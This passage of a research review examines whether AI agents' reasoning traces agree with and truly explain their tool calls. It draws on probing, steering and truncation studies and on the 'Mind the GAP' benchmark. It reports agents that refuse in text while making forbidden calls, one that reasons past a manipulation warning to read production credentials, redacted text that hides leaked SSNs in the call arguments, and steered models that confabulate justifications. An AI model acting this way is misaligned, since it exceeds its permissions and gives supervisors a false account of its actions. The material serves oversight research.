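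*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) tests whether agents that operate mobile phone screens act as their reasoning implies. A judge model infers several times from each reasoning trace which action should follow, and the paper compares the most frequent answer with the agent's actual action. In a sample of 108 mismatches, 66 (61.1%) involved the wrong type of action, 40 (37.0%) the right type with the wrong target on the screen, and 2 an invalid action. The paper treats wrong types as planning errors and wrong targets as mostly perception errors. These figures are shares of the mismatches, so they don't show how common mismatches are. A phone agent that taps the wrong button may also have misread the screen, which makes it a different case from an agent that writes a wrong amount.

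Some mismatches occur because the software between a model and a tool can alter a call. The recorded history doesn't show what each piece of software received, and *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) argues that evaluators then wrongly blame the model. It cites an analysis of 3,864 bug reports for three coding agents, in which command execution problems made up 25.0% of the reports. If the refund agent's call contains 49.99 but the payment service receives 4999 because one program counts in dollars and another in cents, the customer gets the wrong refund even though the trace and the call agree. A supervisor therefore needs to compare the trace with the call that the model generated, and that call with the action that the tool performed.

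### Searches that follow from a mistaken thought

*Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) defines "think-search faithfulness" for agents that answer questions by searching. A search query is faithful if it is a direct and necessary consequence of a gap in the agent's information that the thought just before it identifies or implies. This report calls that property consistency, not faithfulness.

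Zhou and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether each query followed from its thought. They also measured whether each thought took account of the documents the agent had just retrieved. The table gives the share of cases that passed each check on Natural Questions, a set of general questions, and on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents.

| Agent | Query follows from thought: Natural Questions | HotpotQA | Thought uses the documents: Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
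|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.935 | 0.817 | 0.685 | 0.564 |
| Search-R1, also rewarded for correct format | 0.906 | 0.827 | 0.241 | 0.236 |
| ReSearch (base model) | 0.869 | 0.808 | 0.707 | 0.586 |
| DeSA-7B | 0.627 | 0.256 | 0.255 | 0.160 |

The paper's text describes think-search faithfulness as high for every agent tested, but its own scores for DeSA-7B contradict this. DeSA-7B was still about as accurate as Search-R1 (46.8% against 48.0% correct on Natural Questions), so accuracy didn't reveal the difference in faithfulness. In the paper's manual review, searches usually failed the check because the agent hadn't reasoned about its next query at all, not because it had planned a different one.

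The high scores are also weak evidence that the judge can recognize a bad query. As a second check, Zhou and colleagues used a smaller model that tests whether one text implies another. On Search-R1's queries for Natural Questions, this model and the judge gave the same verdict 94.7% of the time. But both approved nearly every query and rarely flagged the same ones, so their agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.058, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

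An agent can pass the think-search check while ignoring what it has found. In one example, Search-R1 retrieved a document that named a man's parents as Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman. The agent then wrote that there was no information about Louisa Goldman's husband and based its next query on that. Zhou and colleagues use the same run to illustrate good think-search faithfulness. The version of Search-R1 with the format reward often ignored the documents altogether. Its thoughts in those cases only announced the next search, so they were easy to act on. For example, it wrote that it needed to find out who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, searched, received the results, and wrote the same kind of sentence again.

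Training can make an agent's reasoning draw more on retrieved documents without making its searches match that reasoning any better. Zhou and colleagues rewarded Search-R1 for thoughts that used the retrieved documents, and its average score on that measure rose from 0.608 to 0.697 across seven sets of questions. The same model assigned the reward and did the scoring, so the gain may be somewhat inflated. The think-search score, which measures how well the searches match the reasoning, barely changed, going from 0.846 to 0.842.

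The problem extends beyond small search agents. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) studies agents in which a planner sets sub-goals and an actor carries them out. With the same model in both roles, the planner and actor disagreed about the current state of the task in 26.5% of cases for Claude Opus 5 and 41.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Replacing screenshots with structured text reduced these rates to 9.6% and 2.5%. Even when the actor followed the sub-goals perfectly, 82.9% of cases contained at least one such disagreement. At the refund desk, if one kettle shipped according to the planner and two according to the actor, both could still choose to refund C2, and comparing the plan with the action would not reveal the disagreement.

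### Refusals that accompany forbidden calls

*Mind the GAP* studies a more alarming kind of disagreement, in which an agent refuses a request in its text but makes the forbidden tool call. The benchmark has 17,420 runs from February 2026 with six models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2.5). The agents had simulated tools in six fields, including finance, law and pharmaceuticals. The prompts were adversarial in 13,533 runs, so the results don't show how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. The other runs used legitimate requests to measure false alarms.

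Fixed rules determine whether a tool call is forbidden, and a pattern matcher checks the agent's final message for a refusal. A run counts as a "GAP" case if the agent attempted at least one forbidden call, but its final message contains a refusal and reveals none of the planted personal data.

When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and attempted forbidden calls in 211 of them, or 79.3%. The share was 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 34.3% to 53.2% for the other models. When the system prompt instead told the agents to check that each action was authorized, 219 GAP cases remained across the six models, or about 5% of the adversarial runs in that condition. The share of refusals with a forbidden call then ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's figure is probably too high, because the rules also flagged 14.2% of its runs on legitimate requests.

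The refusal scored in these figures comes in the final message, after all the tool calls, so it isn't a stated decision that the agent then broke. An agent could query a record, see that it is confidential, and refuse to pass it on. *Mind the GAP* argues against this reading because 167 of the 219 cases contained only one forbidden call, which it says is hard to explain as exploration. But an agent that changed its mind after one lookup would produce the same pattern. The paper's stronger argument is that the query is itself the violation, whatever the agent does with the result. For a supervisor, a refusal in the final message doesn't show that the agent did nothing wrong, and it comes too late to stop a call.

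The traces before the calls are closer to what a supervisor needs. In an exploratory analysis, a keyword classifier sorted 4,972 runs with forbidden calls by how the agent had failed. The classifier placed 222 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 254 failures (87%) in a category for agents that acknowledge the risk and then proceed. Nobody measured the classifier's error rate. Across all models, it put 629 of the 636 failures in the legal scenarios into this category, possibly because ordinary legal words such as "privilege" matched its keywords.

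One of Claude's traces shows how such a failure can happen. The agent recognized that someone was trying to manipulate it and listed what it should do, including following proper security practices. It then reasoned that the tools' own access controls would check whether the user had permission, and tried to read four production credentials. The controls blocked it in this run. The agent's action matched its last stated decision, which was to proceed and rely on the controls. As in the poker hand, it was the decision that didn't match the principles the agent had written down earlier.

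A supervisor who read this trace before the call would have had good reason to stop it. But naming a risk may not be a reliable warning sign in general. Claude made no forbidden call in most of its adversarial runs, and may well have named the risk in many of those too. Without knowing how often it did, we can't calculate a likelihood ratio to measure how strongly naming a risk predicts a forbidden call. A more specific sign might be the agent naming a risk and then giving a reason why someone or something else will take care of it.

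GPT-5.2 showed a different pattern. In 432 of its 900 failures, the classifier found refusals or disclaimers in the text alongside forbidden calls. In some of these, the text contained placeholders such as "[REDACTED]" while the tool call's arguments contained the real social security numbers or credentials. *Mind the GAP* hypothesizes that developers train models for safety mainly on text and that this training only partly carries over to tool calls, but it did not examine the models' internals. Whatever the cause, a supervisor who wants to know what an agent is about to send should read the arguments.

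### When agreement is useful

Some uses of a trace require it to match the action. If a person approves "refund C2, $49.99" based on the trace, the approval is worthless if the call contains 499.90. Agreement also matters when an auditor uses stated decisions to reconstruct what an agent did, or when a monitor uses them to predict the next call. In these cases a framework can require a decision tag and block any call that doesn't match it. Other uses don't require agreement. If the refund agent writes that it wants to get rid of the customer by any means, the supervisor has learned something important even if the next call isn't the one the agent announced.

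Agreement between an agent's reasoning and its action is weak evidence that the action can be trusted, because agreement is so common. At a mismatch rate of 0.7%, about 13 of Haiku's 1,928 readable poker decisions would have differed from their tags. Even if all 13 were among the 731 decisions that broke the reference rule, a check for mismatches would have caught fewer than 2% of those 731. Breaking a crude poker rule isn't the same as taking an untrustworthy action, but the check would catch a similarly small share of bad actions by any agent that reliably carries out its bad decisions. A mismatch is still a good reason to stop a call.

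Agreement between the reasoning and the action also doesn't show that the reasoning is faithful. If the agent had decided on the refund because of the customer's threat of a bad review, before it wrote anything, the trace, the tag and the call could still be the same as if it had decided because of the duplicate charge. Comparing them therefore can't show which reason led to the refund.

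## Is the decision to act made before the reasoning is written?

The text of a reasoning trace can't show whether the agent decided before writing it, but the model's activations might. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from just before the first token of reasoning, and the probes could usually predict whether the model would call a tool. The researchers conclude that models can "encode action choices before they begin to deliberate in text". But the predictions don't show that the choice is final at that point, because the probes could be detecting an inclination from the prompt that reasoning can still change.

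### Predicting a tool call before the trace begins

The experiment treats the model's action as a yes-or-no choice about whether to call a tool. It uses two benchmarks. In When2Call, each case contains a request and a list of tools, which may be empty. The correct response is to call a tool in about 57% of cases, answer directly in 12%, ask for missing information in 14%, and say that the tools can't help in 17%. The other benchmark combines two parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), one with simple requests that an available tool can handle and one with requests that none of the tools fit.

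Esakkiraja and colleagues gave these cases to two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and noted whether each model called a tool. They also recorded activations at nine positions in each response. These ran from just before the first reasoning token, through several points between 5% and 75% of the way through the trace, to the first token after it. For each position and each layer they sampled, they trained a separate probe:

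ŷ = σ(**w** · **x**), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

Here **x** is the vector of activations and **w** is the weights the probe learns. The function σ turns their product into ŷ, the estimated probability of a tool call. The probe predicts a call if ŷ is at least 0.5. It learns from examples of what the model did, whether or not that was the correct response.

The researchers evaluated the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random case in which the model called a tool than to a random case in which it didn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before the model wrote any reasoning, the best layer's probe had an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three of them.

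The early probes' predictions agreed with those from the last reasoning token in over 80% of cases, and the late predictions matched the model's action almost perfectly. That makes the early probes much more accurate than always guessing "call", which would be right in about 57% of When2Call cases if the model followed the benchmark's labels. But they still predicted a different action from the one the model took in a sizeable minority of cases, so the 95% figure is not their accuracy.

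The probes did noticeably worse about 5% of the way into the trace, then recovered by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that reasoning introduces uncertainty at first, but the dip may come from the probing method. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that probes that read a single token performed near chance on long traces, while probes that combined many tokens did well. An early token may mostly carry information about the sentence in progress, so a probe that reads it could do worse even if the model's inclination hasn't changed.

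### Steering the model toward or away from a call

To test whether the early signal affects the action, Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered the models. They took the activations from just before the reasoning, averaged those from cases with a tool call (**μ**₊) and those from cases without one (**μ**₋), and used the difference as a steering vector:

**v** = **μ**₊ − **μ**₋

**h**′ = **h** + α**v**

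Here **h** is the model's activation at the chosen layer, and α sets the strength of the push, toward a tool call if positive and away from one if negative. The table shows how often the strongest push flipped the action with reasoning on. The researchers tested 100 cases in each direction, none of which they had used to compute the vector.

| Model | Benchmark | Pushed toward a call | Pushed away from a call |
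|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 53% | 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 21% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 79% | 58% |

The 49% is slightly uncertain, because the paper elsewhere reports 45 flips out of 100 for the same setting. The strongest setting was 12, except for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where the activations were much larger and the researchers went up to 30.

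With reasoning turned off, Qwen3-4B flipped its action less often. Steering it toward a call flipped 29% of cases on When2Call and 27% on BFCL, while steering it away from a call flipped 20% on BFCL. GLM-Z1-9B couldn't run without reasoning in this setup. As a control, the researchers steered both models with a vector of similar size that separates true from false statements in a logic benchmark. This flipped no actions, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the flips in the table.

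In one case, a user asks Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark", and the only tool is `set_volume`. Without steering, the probe puts the probability of a tool call at 0.16. The model reasons that changing the volume doesn't play music and tells the user that it can't play the song. When steered toward a call, it again notes that the request is about playing music, not volume. It then writes that the user may want to play the song and that the available function is `set_volume`, and concludes, "So the correct action is to set the volume to 100." It calls `set_volume(volume=100)`.

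The stated decision matches the call, so the call would pass a consistency check. A supervisor who read the whole trace could still catch the mistake, because the model acknowledges that the tool doesn't fit before using it. Invented facts would be harder to catch. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked how common these were by comparing each steered response with the original and choosing one of six descriptions. One was "confabulated support", in which the model invents facts, default values or a user's intentions to justify its action.

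When steering flipped the model toward a call and the two judges agreed on how to describe the trace, they chose confabulated support in 53 of 58 cases for Qwen3-4B on When2Call and 21 of 38 on BFCL. For GLM-Z1-9B, they chose it in 11 of 18 cases on When2Call and 23 of 47 on BFCL. In most of the other cases, the model mentioned an obstacle and then dismissed it, as with `set_volume`. When steering flipped the model away from a call, the judges agreed on confabulated support in only 4 of 88 cases, and the traces were more often long and hesitant. For example, Qwen3-4B normally searched for a unisex salon in Pleasanton. When steered, it expressed doubt about whether the city name was enough without a state, and then asked the user for more details.

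This difference makes sense because the cases for pushing toward a call often lacked a suitable tool or necessary information, so the model could hardly make the call without inventing something. To avoid a call, it only needed to find a reason for doubt. The results show that these models can write reasons for an action that steering caused, but not how often they rationalize their actions without steering.

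### A decision or an inclination

The activations just before the first reasoning token depend only on the prompt. If someone runs the same prompt 50 times with random sampling, the early probe gives every run the same score, even if the model calls a tool in 30 runs and not in the other 20. The score can therefore show at most how likely a call is, given that prompt. If the model acts the same way in all 50 runs, it's reasonable to say that the prompt determined the decision. Otherwise, something that happens later determines whether the model calls the tool. Esakkiraja and colleagues don't report such a test.

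The probe may also be detecting something simpler than the model's coming action, such as a property of the prompt. In the BFCL cases, a tool either fits the request or doesn't, and a model that handles these cases well will call a tool when one fits and not otherwise. A probe that detects whether a tool fits would predict the action very well, even if the model hadn't yet chosen an action. Similarly, a probe for the refund agent might learn to recognize an order record with two equal charges.

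The steering results are also hard to interpret. The researchers computed the vector from early activations, but they added it while the model processed the prompt and at every token of reasoning up to the call. The vector may have changed an early decision, but it may also have influenced each sentence of the reasoning or made the call more likely at the end.

Two features of the data suggest that the reasoning affected the decision. Steering flipped decisions more often with reasoning on than off, which is surprising if the reasoning only justifies a decision already made. One explanation is that steering is applied throughout the response, so a longer response gives it more chances to change the outcome. The cases that flipped also had longer traces before any steering, on average, for both models, both benchmarks and both directions, although one difference was tiny. On When2Call, for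 example, Qwen3-4B's original traces averaged 420 tokens in cases that later flipped toward a call and 158 in cases that didn't. Steering therefore seems to have worked best where the model had more to work out.

The following controls would help to separate these possibilities.

| Possible explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The probe detects a property of the request, such as whether a tool fits. | Compare it with a classifier that reads only the text of the prompt, and test both on cases where the model took the wrong action. |
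| The early signal is an inclination that reasoning can overturn. | Run each prompt many times and measure how often the action changes. |
| Steering changes the reasoning or the call instead of an early decision. | Steer only at the end of the prompt, only during the reasoning, or only after it, and compare the flip rates. |
| Many strong pushes would have the same effect. | Repeat the steering with many random vectors of the same size. |

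Another limitation is the size of the steered models, which have about 4 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that companies are likely to trust with payments. The researchers also trained probes on the larger GPT-OSS-20B and found the same general pattern, but the probes' early readings matched their final ones less often. They didn't steer this model because its architecture would have required a different technique.

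### Needing a tool and calling it

The early activations may contain information about whether the model needs a tool as well as whether it will call one. Needing a tool and calling one are correlated in many benchmarks, so a probe trained to detect one could partly be detecting the other. Two studies from May 2026 examine them separately.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built a benchmark of 18 simulated environments. Its tasks range from easy ones, such as naming the capital of France, to ones a model can hardly do alone, such as multiplying numbers in the trillions or answering questions about fictional entities. The researchers had each model attempt the tasks without tools and labelled those it failed as requiring a tool. They then trained a probe to predict this label from the activations at the last token of the prompt. Across six models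 with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, the AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96.

The models still called tools far too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool didn't reliably help. It reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%, because the model wrote that it would call a tool but then failed to produce a valid call.

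Sun and colleagues conclude that the models know when they need a tool but don't act on this knowledge. A probe score alone doesn't establish that the models know this. The training and test tasks came from the same environments, so the probe could have learned which features make a task hard, such as long numbers. It detected more than the broad difference between easy and hard tasks, since its AUROCs within each difficulty level ranged from 0.83 to 0.96. But the model may contain the information the probe detected without using it to judge its own ability.

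Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, trained one probe to predict whether a model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. They ran four models without tools, ten times on each of 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions, and counted a tool as unnecessary only if the model was right every time. They then gave the models a calculator or a search tool. Depending on the model, it called a tool it didn't need or failed to call one it did need on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions.

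Both probes detected usable signals in the activations, although the signal for need was weaker on the factual questions. Cheng and colleagues then measured the cosine of the angle between the two probes' directions, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. At the last token of the prompt, the cosine was close to 0 in the late layers, which most directly determine what the model generates next. In Llama-3.1-70B's final layer, it was −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for the factual questions.

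Together, the two studies suggest that a model can represent its need for a tool without that representation controlling the call. The angle between the two probe directions is weak evidence of this on its own, because unrelated directions are usually almost at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions. Information about the need could also influence the call in a way that neither probe captures. In the middle layers of the Qwen models, the two directions were partly aligned.

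A second experiment provides better evidence. Cheng and colleagues forced a tool call whenever the probe detected a need and blocked it otherwise. On arithmetic problems that the probe hadn't seen, this reduced the mismatch from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B needed the calculator in only about 14.5% of all the problems, so never calling it would have achieved most of that reduction. But Llama-3.1-8B needed it in about 40.6%, so never calling it would not explain the improvement, which must come from information in the activations that the model wasn't using well.

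Cheng and colleagues could also change the call by steering along the direction of the call probe. This corrected 94.5% to 100% of the mismatched arithmetic cases they steered and 66.2% to 99.1% of the factual ones. These rates are higher than those in the study by Esakkiraja and colleagues, but the two studies are hard to compare because Cheng and colleagues tried several steering strengths and their models acted without reasoning first. The first generated token determined whether there was a tool call, so the results can't show whether reasoning would have corrected the decision.

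A probe might detect that the refund agent needs to look up the order before it can decide, but a supervisor shouldn't conclude from this that the agent will look it up. Detecting whether the agent needs the lookup and predicting whether it will do it require separate probes and tests.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

Studies of question answering provide more evidence on early decisions, although their models choose between answers instead of calling tools. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence contained an anachronism or whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The models reasoned before they answered, but their developers hadn't trained them specifically to reason at length.

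A probe at the last token before the reasoning predicted the answer almost perfectly for anachronisms (AUROCs of 0.988 or more), but less well for logical deduction (0.69 to 0.88). The difference roughly follows how much the models needed to reason. Reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6% on logical deduction, but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on anachronisms.

Cox and colleagues then steered the models during reasoning and answering, and could often flip more than half of the answers. A high flip rate can be misleading without a good control, because a model that has lost the ability to reason would get about half of these yes-or-no questions wrong by guessing. For each question, the researchers also tried a random vector of the same size as the steering vector and at right angles to it, which is a stronger control than a single unrelated vector. The random vectors flipped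 a fair number of answers too, especially in the smaller models, but the steering vector always flipped more.

In some steered cases, the model wrote a false premise that led to the new answer. In others, it wrote true premises and then a conclusion that didn't follow from them. For example, Gemma 2 2B wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then answered that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible. Cox and colleagues argue that steering can't have changed the answer through the reasoning in these cases, because the reasoning still supported the original answer. This is a good argument for those cases, but it doesn't show that steering bypassed the reasoning in the cases with false premises. It also doesn't show that the answer was fixed at the start, because the steering continued throughout the response.

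They also doubt that their probes detect a specific decision such as "my answer is A". They think the probes more likely pick up general concepts, such as "impossible", which determine the answer once the model applies them to a question. The probe for tool calls may similarly detect whether a tool fits the request.

The results were different for GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. The early probes were considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms, where the AUROC was still above 0.9. Steering had barely more effect than random vectors, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues speculate that training makes reasoning models rely more on the reasoning they write. They tested only one such model, and their method may not work well on it, but the result is a reason not to assume that early signals have the same influence in all models.

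### When reasoning changes the model's belief

Boppana and colleagues tracked answers through the whole trace in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. They used three methods to predict the model's final answer from an unfinished trace. The first was a probe that combined the activations of all the tokens so far. The second cut the trace short and made the model answer immediately. The third used another language model as a monitor to check whether the text so far had reached an answer.

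On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the monitor could identify an answer only after the text revealed it. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe gave one of them high confidence from the first step. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

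Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence cut token use by 68% and kept 97% of the model's original accuracy on MMLU. Much of the later text was therefore unnecessary for the answer, although a supervisor might still find it useful.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions, all three methods instead started near chance and improved gradually as the model reasoned. To compare the benchmarks, Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over the trace, with 0 meaning that they rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions its text lagged somewhat behind its activations.

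The model's belief could also change on an easier question. When asked what a line of Python 3 would print, DeepSeek-R1 first leaned toward the correct answer for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38, the model considered how the two versions differ and corrected itself, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. An early probe reading would therefore have predicted the wrong answer.

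Backtracking (such as a "wait") or a sudden realization in a trace isn't a reliable sign that the model is changing its mind. Boppana and colleagues say that these occur "almost exclusively" in traces where the probe shows large changes in belief, but on MMLU they made up 2.0% of steps in traces with constant high confidence and 4.5% in the others. The timing also differed between models. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations tended to follow a change in the probe's reading. In GPT-OSS-120B, they tended to come before it, which could mean that writing them changed the model's belief. These patterns varied with the length of the window in which the researchers looked for changes.

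Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested whether nine open-weight models commit to an answer before writing it, using seven benchmarks. They counted a model as committed once its activations gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3, and checked at each step whether that answer had appeared in the text yet. The activations and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the detected mismatches, the probability barely changed from one step to the next. The researchers interpret these steps as text that the model writes after it has committed to an answer.

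Their definition doesn't require this, because a step also counts if the answer has already appeared in the text but its probability in the activations is low and stays low. This could happen if the model mentions the correct option while considering it. An estimated 85.4% of these steps came from traces in which the model hadn't committed to the answer at least two steps before writing it. The researchers take this to show that the two kinds of mismatch are independent, but it also means most of these steps aren't clear examples of reasoning after an early decision.

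There is better evidence that many of these steps weren't needed. Replacing their text left accuracy almost unchanged, while replacing nearby or random steps lowered it more. But a whole trace can be necessary even when agreement in timing is low. On ProsQA, a benchmark about finding paths through a network of facts, the models got almost nothing right without reasoning and more than 94% right with it, though agreement in timing was below 0.37 for all nine models. Whatever the activations contained early in those traces, the models still needed the reasoning to answer correctly.

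ProsQA also accounts for a result that seems to conflict with the other studies. Li, Yang and colleagues found that reasoning helped most on the benchmarks where its timing agreed least with the activations (a correlation of −0.42). Without ProsQA, the correlation was 0.09, so the data don't support a general rule. Boppana and colleagues and Cox and colleagues found a more consistent pattern. In both studies, early answers were common where the model didn't need reasoning and less common where it had to work something out.

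By analogy, an agent may decide to refund an obvious duplicate charge as soon as the order record is in the prompt. If it has to reconcile several orders, partial refunds and an exception in the shop's rules, its action is more likely to depend on the reasoning it writes. In that case, an early probe reading is a poor substitute for waiting until the reasoning is complete.

### Early decisions and true explanations

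Even if an agent decides early, its later explanation may be true. A mechanic may recognize a worn bearing by its sound and only afterwards explain, correctly, that the sound was the clue. Similarly, the refund agent's activations may make a refund more likely as soon as the model has read about C1 and C2. If they do so because C2 is a duplicate, a trace that cites the duplicate gives the correct reason, even if it wrongly suggests that the agent was undecided at first.

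Cox and colleagues give a related argument for why a model might reason this way. If the model is already confident, working everything out again wastes computation, and keeping its first answer may be better than following a mistake in its own reasoning. But when the first answer is wrong, the same habit can lead the model to invent premises or ignore what it has written.

The invented reasons in the steering experiments don't refute this defence, because the researchers caused the action by adding a vector, and nothing in the prompt could have justified the change. In ordinary use, the early inclination comes from the prompt, which may contain both good and bad reasons for the action.

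To find out which details in the prompt mattered, a researcher could change the prompt and read the probe again before the agent writes anything. If removing the second charge from the record lowers the probability of a refund, the early inclination depends on the duplicate charge, and the explanation in the trace is accurate on that point. If the probability falls only when the customer's threat of a bad review is removed, the explanation is false, whether the agent decided before writing the trace or while writing it.

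## Does changing the reasoning change the tool call?

Removing a charge from the order record can show whether the refund agent's decision depends on that charge, but not whether the agent's written reasoning affects the decision. To test the reasoning, a researcher changes only that part of the prompt and has the model generate the tool call again. If the agent refunds C2 no matter how the researcher changes the reasoning, the reasoning made no difference to that call. Most of these experiments use open-weight models, because researchers can't edit reasoning that a provider encrypts.

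### Measuring the effect of an edit

Let *s* be the situation (the prompt, the history and all tool results) and *a* a particular tool call, such as a refund of C2. The researcher prepares two altered traces. One changes the content in question (*r*ₑ), and the other is a control that changes the text but keeps that content (*r*꜀). The effect of the edit is the difference in the probability of the call:

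effect = P(*a* | *s*, *r*꜀) − P(*a* | *s*, *r*ₑ)

The researcher estimates each probability by letting the model continue from the same point many times and counting the calls. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Version | Trace before the call | Refunds of C2 in 100 runs (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Only one kettle shipped, so C2 is a duplicate. Refund C2. | 96 |
| Control | A single kettle has shipped, which makes C2 a duplicate. Refund C2. | 90 |
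| Edit | Two kettles shipped, so C2 is not a duplicate. Decline. | 35 |

Measured against the control, the effect is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.66. Without the control, it would seem to be 0.96 − 0.35 = 0.61, because rewording alone prevented some refunds. In 35 runs, the agent issued the refund even though the reasoning in the trace was to decline it, probably because the order record was still in its context.

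An effect of 0.55 would mean that this part of the trace strongly influences the call, but the trace could still omit other influences, and the refund could still be wrong.

The result also depends on whether the model can continue reasoning after the edit. If it has to make the call immediately, the test measures how strongly the altered text influences the call. If it can continue, it may correct the altered text before making the call, as it might in ordinary use.

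### Ways to alter a trace

| Alteration | Refund example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cut the trace after "C1 and C2 are a minute apart" and make the agent act. | The agent has to act when it would have kept reasoning. |
| Paraphrase | Have another model reword the trace. | The new wording may sound more or less certain. |
| Inserted error | Add "The record shows two kettles." | The agent may correct the error. |
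| Replacement | Swap the trace for a different one, or for meaningless filler. | The new text may be unlike anything the model would write. |
| Resampling | Delete a sentence and let the model write on from there. | The deleted idea may come back later. |

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023), an early and influential study of this kind, examined answers to questions, not tool calls. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) cites it as evidence that models can reach the same answer even after someone truncates or corrupts their reasoning. Such a model may not have needed its reasoning, but later experiments suggest other explanations.

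### When the answer settles

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) truncated reasoning traces to find out which sentences still affect the answer. They cut each trace after every sentence in turn, made the model answer immediately, and recorded its confidence *p*ᵢ after sentence *i*. The "commitment boundary" is the sentence with the largest increase in confidence, *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁.

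They tested three open-weight models on mathematics, logic and science problems. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so a single sentence usually accounted for most of the change. Gemma 4 often reached the boundary after 13 to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%. Before the boundary, the models sometimes became confident in a different answer and then revised it. After it, they often kept hedging and checking, but their answers stayed the same.

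Scalena and colleagues also changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs if the changes were before or at the boundary, and in 95% if they were after it. When they changed half of the numbers, it kept its answer in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers removed everything after the boundary when they changed the earlier numbers, so the model couldn't use later text to recover, but they kept the earlier reasoning intact when they changed the later numbers. Even with that reasoning intact, changing half of the later numbers altered 28% of the answers, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that this part of the trace has little to no impact.

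Scalena and colleagues also found that the position of the boundary depended more on the model than on task difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues found that difficulty mattered a lot. One reason may be that Scalena and colleagues excluded problems the model could solve without reasoning, where early answers are most likely.

Truncation can also make an answer look settled too soon. If someone cut off the refund agent's reasoning after "only one kettle has shipped", the agent might issue the refund, but if they cut it off one sentence later, after "but a second kettle may still be waiting to ship", it might look up the order again. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) therefore checks at each cut whether the model can give the correct answer and whether it still gives that answer at every later cut.

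Scalena and colleagues didn't test agents that use tools, and they warn that such agents may not have a similar boundary. An agent makes many decisions in one run, and a sentence of reasoning that doesn't affect the next call may still affect a later one if it stays in the context.

### Truncation without a control

Mendi and Bent studied a decision closer to a tool call. Their agent follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is the right choice about 13% of the time. They used Qwen3-8B, which can run with or without reasoning.

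| Error | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks when it should stay silent | 98.9% | 23.2% |
| Stays silent when it should speak | 2.6% | 57.9% |

The model spoke at almost every opportunity without reasoning, but when it reasoned it was much more selective and missed most of the moments when it should have spoken. Prompting GPT-5.1 to reason raised its rate of unwanted interruptions from 47.3% to 73.2%. A developer who turns on reasoning to see how an agent makes its decisions may therefore change those decisions.

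When Mendi and Bent cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning in half, 27.7% of its decisions changed. When they used neutral filler of the same length instead, 40.3% changed, nearly all from staying silent to speaking, which is what the model does without reasoning. Much of the 27.7% therefore seems to come from disrupting the reasoning rather than from losing what the missing half said.

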